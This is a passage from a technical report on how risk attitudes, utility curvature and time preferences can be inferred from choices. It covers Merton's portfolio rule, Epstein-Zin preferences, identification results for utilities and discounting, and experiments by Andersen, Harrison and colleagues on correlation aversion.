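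Asking more questions would not solve this. In *Eliciting risk attitudes*, Crosetto (2025) distinguishes measurement error from bias specific to a task. The model of Liu, Liu and Wei handles measurement error, because random mistakes average out, but a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction looks just like a risk attitude. Complicated questions may make both problems worse. In the sample question from Liu, Liu and Wei, for example, the investor chooses between two portfolios, each described by eleven loss figures.

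Answers may also be less reliable when they have no real consequences. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* recommends offering people choices, such as between an even chance of $100 or nothing and an even chance of $70 or $20, and then paying them the result. This works for money, but nobody can give a driver a real 14 per cent chance of a crash, so the driver's answers about crashes have to be hypothetical or come from a simulator where crashing does no harm.

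Even well-measured risk attitudes may not predict what people do elsewhere. In the small study by Lazzati and Metelli, a generic square-root utility fitted most participants' play in a five-step game better than the utility measured from their own choices between gambles. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, describe the evidence linking measured risk aversion to behaviour outside the laboratory as often puzzling. They add measures of other traits, such as temperance, a preference for spreading independent risks across different situations rather than facing them together. If such traits matter in real tasks, a list of candidates that differ only in CVaR level will not capture them.

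## What do saving and investment choices reveal about risk attitude?

Economists can study people's risk attitudes from what they spend, save and invest because money has a known unit, unlike the reward lost in a crash. Their models show more exactly what such choices can reveal.

### Merton's rule in reverse

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how an investor should divide their wealth between stocks and a safe asset. Suppose the investor has power utility,

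U(x) = x^(1−A) / (1−A),

where A is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a risk-neutral investor and 1/2 for the square root used in earlier examples. Over a short period, putting a share s of wealth in stocks adds s times the excess return, which is the average return on stocks above the safe interest rate. The risk costs the investor the equivalent of A/2 times s² times the variance. The best balance is

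s = excess return / (A × variance).

An observer who sees s can solve for A. If the excess return is 0.06 a year, the volatility is 0.2 (so the variance is 0.04) and the investor holds half their wealth in stocks, then A = 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.04) = 3. Someone with A = 3 would give up about 1.5 per cent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of it.

The unit of money doesn't affect A, but wealth that the observer can't see does. If the investor has an equal amount in a savings account elsewhere, only a quarter of their total wealth is in stocks, and A is 6.

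The observer also needs to know what return the investor expects. Someone who expects an excess return of 0.03 and holds half their wealth in stocks has a risk aversion of A = 1.5. Past returns are a poor guide to what a reasonable investor would expect, because with a volatility of 0.2, an average over 25 years has a standard error of 0.04. If the average excess return is 0.06, going one standard error down to 0.02 gives A = 1 for the same investor, and going one up to 0.10 gives A = 5.

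### One parameter for risk and time

Merton's investor also decides how much to spend each year. The usual model adds up the discounted utilities of each year's spending and averages this total over possible outcomes. In this report's terms, the utility of a year's spending is the reward, the discounted total is the return, and the investor is risk-neutral about the return. A concave reward makes the investor avoid both risky stocks and uneven spending across years.

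The same A therefore has to explain both. If nothing is uncertain, planned spending grows each year by roughly

(interest rate − rate of impatience) / A.

With A = 3, raising the interest rate by one percentage point raises planned spending growth by a third of a point. If an investor's spending growth rose by only a tenth of a point, A would have to be 10, and by Merton's rule they should hold just 15 per cent of their wealth in stocks. No value of A fits an investor who responds this weakly to interest rates and still holds half their wealth in stocks. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a serious problem in economics, because people's apparent reluctance to shift spending between periods implies absurdly high risk aversion.

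Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two in 1989 by giving each its own parameter. Their investor evaluates the future in two steps. They first convert next year's uncertain value V′ into the certain amount M that they would find equally good:

M = (E[V′^(1−A)])^(1/(1−A)).

They then combine M with this year's spending C:

V = [(1 − γ) C^(1−1/ψ) + γ M^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

Here γ is the discount factor, and ψ measures how willing the investor is to move spending between years. If next year's value is equally likely to be 150 or 50, an investor with A = 3 values it the same as a certain 67, whatever ψ is. When ψ = 1/A, the model ranks plans the same way as the usual one.

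If returns are independent from year to year, the share in stocks still follows Merton's rule and reveals A, while the response of spending to interest rates reveals ψ. But separating A from ψ oddly implies that an investor whose A is above 1/ψ would pay to learn their future income early, even if they could do nothing with the information.

### What spending alone leaves open

Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2011), in *Utility theory front to back*, ask which utilities could explain a given pattern of behaviour. They start with an investor who has savings, no risky asset and no interest, and who decides only how fast to spend. The utility of spending can depend on the date. Infinitely many utilities fit the investor's behaviour, even if the observer knows what the investor would spend at every date and every level of wealth.

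Suppose the investor always spends at a yearly rate of one-tenth of their remaining wealth. Starting from 100, they spend at a rate of 10 at first and 5 after about seven years. The best plan makes an extra euro equally valuable at every date, so the observer learns that an extra euro is worth as much when spending 10 now as when spending 5 in seven years. Starting from 200, the same investor would spend 20 now and 10 in seven years. The two plans never have the same spending rate at the same date, so the observer cannot tell how the value of an extra euro when spending 20 now compares with its value when spending 10 now.

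With power utility, this means that greater impatience can offset greater curvature. A discount rate of 10 per cent a year with A = 1 produces this spending pattern, as does a rate of 30 per cent with A = 3. Cox and colleagues show that the investor's absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, could fall, stay constant or rise as spending increases.

Some other patterns do rule out certain risk attitudes. In one example, the investor spends so fast that wealth at time t is always below 1/t, however rich they were at the start. No utility function with falling absolute risk aversion fits that pattern.

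Philip Dybvig and Chris Rogers showed in 1997 how to recover a utility function from a single record of spending, under the stronger assumption that the function keeps the same form over time.

### What a risky asset adds

The amount an investor puts in stocks depends on how quickly the value of an extra euro falls as they get richer, which spending alone doesn't reveal. Cox and colleagues prove that if the observer knows how much the investor would spend and how much they would hold in stocks at every date and level of wealth, the utility is determined up to changes that don't affect behaviour.

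Uncertainty also makes it possible to reject the model. The two rules have to satisfy an equation that the economist Fischer Black derived in 1968. If an investor always keeps the same share of wealth in stocks, the equation requires their spending at any given date to be proportional to their wealth. So someone who always keeps half their wealth in stocks, but spends 4 per cent of their wealth a year when they have €100,000 and 6 per cent when they have €1 million, isn't maximising the expected utility of spending under any utility function of this kind. Cox and colleagues point out that rules that fail this test might still be optimal for someone who also values wealth for its own sake.

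Black himself wanted to avoid utility functions. If an investor states how they will spend at every date and level of wealth, and how they would invest today at every level of wealth, the equation gives their future investments.

These results assume that the investor and the observer agree about the market. Without that assumption, Cox and colleagues find that the observer can still recover the volatility the investor believes in, provided that the amount in stocks isn't proportional to wealth, but can't recover the believed Sharpe ratio (the excess return divided by the volatility). Halving both the believed Sharpe ratio and the investor's absolute risk aversion at every level of spending would leave their behavior unchanged. Even a complete record of spending and investment therefore doesn't resolve the confusion between pessimism and risk aversion from Section 4. The observer can still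 tell whether risk aversion rises or falls with spending, because the change multiplies it by the same factor at every level.

### Inferring utilities and discounting together

Robo-advisers need to know their clients' time preferences as well as their attitudes to risk. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, try to infer both from past choices. Their client divides wealth X between a stock and a safe asset, spends at a rate c, and maximises

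E[∫ D(t) U₁(c(t)) dt + D(T) U₂(X(T))].

U₁ is the utility of spending and U₂ is the utility of the wealth left at the final date T. The weight D(t) can rise and fall over time, for example to give extra importance to the years when a child is at university.

A client who doesn't discount exponentially might not want to follow today's plan tomorrow. Cao, Wu and Xu deal with this by adding the current discount weight to the state, much as Lazzati and Metelli added the reward earned so far.

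Their first theorem gives conditions under which the client's optimal policy determines U₁, U₂ and the discounting, up to changes of scale and added constants. The proof works backwards from the final date:

1. Merton's rule, applied at each level of wealth, gives the curvature of U₂. If the client holds half their wealth in stocks at every level, and the market is the one in the earlier example, then U₂′(x) is proportional to x⁻³.
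2. At the final date, an extra euro must be worth as much spent as kept. If the client spends at a rate of 4 per cent of wealth, then U₁′(0.04x) = U₂′(x), which gives U₁.
3. With both utilities known, the way the client's choices change over time gives the discounting.

The conditions rule out cases where one of these steps would fail. The share in stocks must be positive and below the model's upper limit, because a client at the limit might want to hold more. Each rate of spending at the final date must correspond to a single level of wealth. The policies must vary smoothly. Choices at earlier dates must be consistent with the utilities inferred at the end, a requirement similar to Black's equation. The observer must also know the market's interest rate, average return and volatility.

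A second theorem covers clients with no final date. Their problem has no U₂, and the observer starts from any date and discount weight at which they can infer wealth from spending.

Identifying the discounting from a single market is a strong result, because Cheng and colleagues had to design environments to identify a discount factor. But the result requires seeing the client's whole policy, including what the client would do at levels of wealth they never reach. The theorem even assumes we also see what they would choose at discount weights that don't occur on the date in question.

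The theorems also don't separate reward from risk attitude in this report's sense. U₁ applies to the spending at each moment, not to the total, so it is a reward, as in Merton's model. If the client also had a concave utility over the total, the method could represent it only through U₁, U₂ or the discounting.

### The likelihood method and its simulations

For practical use, Cao, Wu and Xu switch to a simpler model with discrete time steps, exponential discounting and a utility function with a few unknown parameters. The client is entropy-regularised, and the noise level is known. They estimate the discount factor and utility parameters by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices.

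The theorem establishes that the true parameters are a stationary point of the expected log-likelihood, which doesn't curve upwards there in any direction. This is weaker than identification, because the likelihood could still be flat in some direction. The curvature depends on how unequally a small change in the parameters affects the values of the available actions. If some combination of changes raises all those values equally, the likelihood is flat in that direction and the change can't be detected from the data.

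They tested the method on two simulated clients:

| | Client who spends and invests | Client who only invests |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 10 | 25 |
| Possible actions | 50 | 5 |
| True discount factor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Utility parameters to find | 1 | 2 |
| Iterations to reach the true values | within 100 | within 1,500 |

The second client also faced a risk that no available asset could offset. Cao, Wu and Xu attribute the slower progress partly to the lack of spending decisions. The first client has to choose between spending now and later, so impatience strongly affects their behaviour. The second client wants more wealth however impatient they are, so their investments contain little information about the discount factor.

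The method found the right parameters from random starting points, which suggests that the likelihood was not flat in these examples. The likelihood plots alone would not have shown this, because each varied one parameter while holding the others at their true values, so they could not reveal whether a change in one parameter could offset a change in another. The paper doesn't report how many choices the method used, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work with one client's records. The clients' discount factor of 0.3 makes them extremely impatient. Although the model's utility parameters are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, the second client's utility rose with the cube of wealth, which makes that client risk-seeking.

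### Measuring impatience without measuring risk aversion

Suppose someone is indifferent between €100 today and €125 in a year. If their utility is linear in money, their discount rate is 25 per cent. If their utility is the square root of money, the later payment gives only √125/√100 ≈ 1.118 times as much utility, so their discount rate is about 12 per cent. *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) notes that the discount rate applies to flows of utility, not money. An observer who wrongly assumes risk neutrality will therefore mistake the effect of curvature in the utility function for impatience.

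In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured both preferences in the same people. In 2003 they had a sample of adult Danes choose between lotteries, which revealed the curvature of their utility, and between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, all with real money. Fitting both kinds of choices together gave a risk aversion of A = 0.74 and a discount rate of 10.1 per cent a year. When the participants were assumed to be risk neutral, the estimated discount rate rose to about 25 per cent.

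The exact correction depends on what participants add the payments to. Andersen and colleagues added ordinary background consumption to each payment before applying the power function. As with the hidden savings account, this starting amount affects how curved the utility function has to be to fit the choices.

The method also assumes that the reward curvature estimated from lotteries applies to delayed payments. If people dislike risk for some reason besides this curvature, the estimate from lotteries will be too high, and the method will overcorrect the discount rate.

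### Gambles over two dates

Andersen and colleagues tested this assumption in 2009 with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. As well as the two earlier kinds of choices, each participant made 40 choices between lotteries that paid out on two dates, between two weeks and a year apart. One prize set used 3,850 and 100 kroner:

- The mixed lottery paid 3,850 on one date and 100 on the other. Chance determined which came first.
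- The matched lottery paid 3,850 on both dates or 100 on both.

When the chances are even, both lotteries give a 50 per cent chance of the large prize on each date. Anyone who maximises the expected sum of utilities over time is therefore indifferent between them, however concave their utility of each payment. A person who prefers the mixed lottery is correlation-averse, meaning they dislike having the same luck on both dates. The driver in Section 3 had the same preference when they paid a toll because ice could cause accidents on both trips.

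To measure this, Andersen and colleagues give each payment a power utility with coefficient A, add the discounted utilities to get G, and apply a second power function, G^(1−η)/(1−η). In this report's terms, the utility of each payment is the reward and η describes the risk attitude. If η is zero, the person is risk-neutral about the return G.

| Model | A | Discount rate | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral about the total | 0.55 | 7.7% | 0 (assumed) |
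| Any attitude to the total | 0.35 | 11.4% | 0.32 |
| Also allowing probability weighting | 0.46 | 9.3% | 0.47 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for η in the second model is 0.23 to 0.40, so the data are inconsistent with risk neutrality about the total. At even odds, the matched lottery pays 3,950 kroner on average over the two dates. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would accept about 1,522 kroner less if the payments were equal and guaranteed. Curvature in the utility of each payment explains 910 kroner of this, and aversion to risk in the total explains the other 612.

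Ordinary lotteries can't separate the two, for the reason given in Section 2. For a single payment, the second model's two power functions combine into one with exponent 0.65 × 0.68 ≈ 0.44, which is equivalent to A ≈ 0.56 with no aversion to risk in the total. This is almost exactly the estimate in the first row. Andersen and colleagues explain that identifying A, η and the discount rate requires all three kinds of choices.

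The sizes of the estimates depend on the chosen formulas. When Andersen and colleagues replaced the second power function with a more flexible curve, the estimated discount rate fell from 11.4 to 1.3 per cent, and the implied A rose to about 0.93. Participants still appeared correlation-averse, so correlation aversion is much better supported than any particular division between reward and risk attitude.

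The interpretation also requires participants to care about when they receive the money. Someone who can freely save and borrow may treat both payments as one sum. The mixed lottery then pays 3,950 kroner for certain, apart from interest, while the matched lottery pays either 7,700 or 200. Such a person could prefer the mixed lottery because they are risk-averse about money in general. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants lack this freedom to save and borrow. They could not reject a linear utility of each payment for students, young people and parents, the pattern expected of people who pool the money.

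Goods are harder to pool than money. In 1980, the psychologist Detlof von Winterfeldt had 18 people choose between lotteries over gallons of petrol and pounds of ground beef. According to Andersen and colleagues, all but two clearly disliked lotteries that gave them either both goods or neither. How strongly people disliked these lotteries appeared unrelated to how risk-averse they were about a single good.
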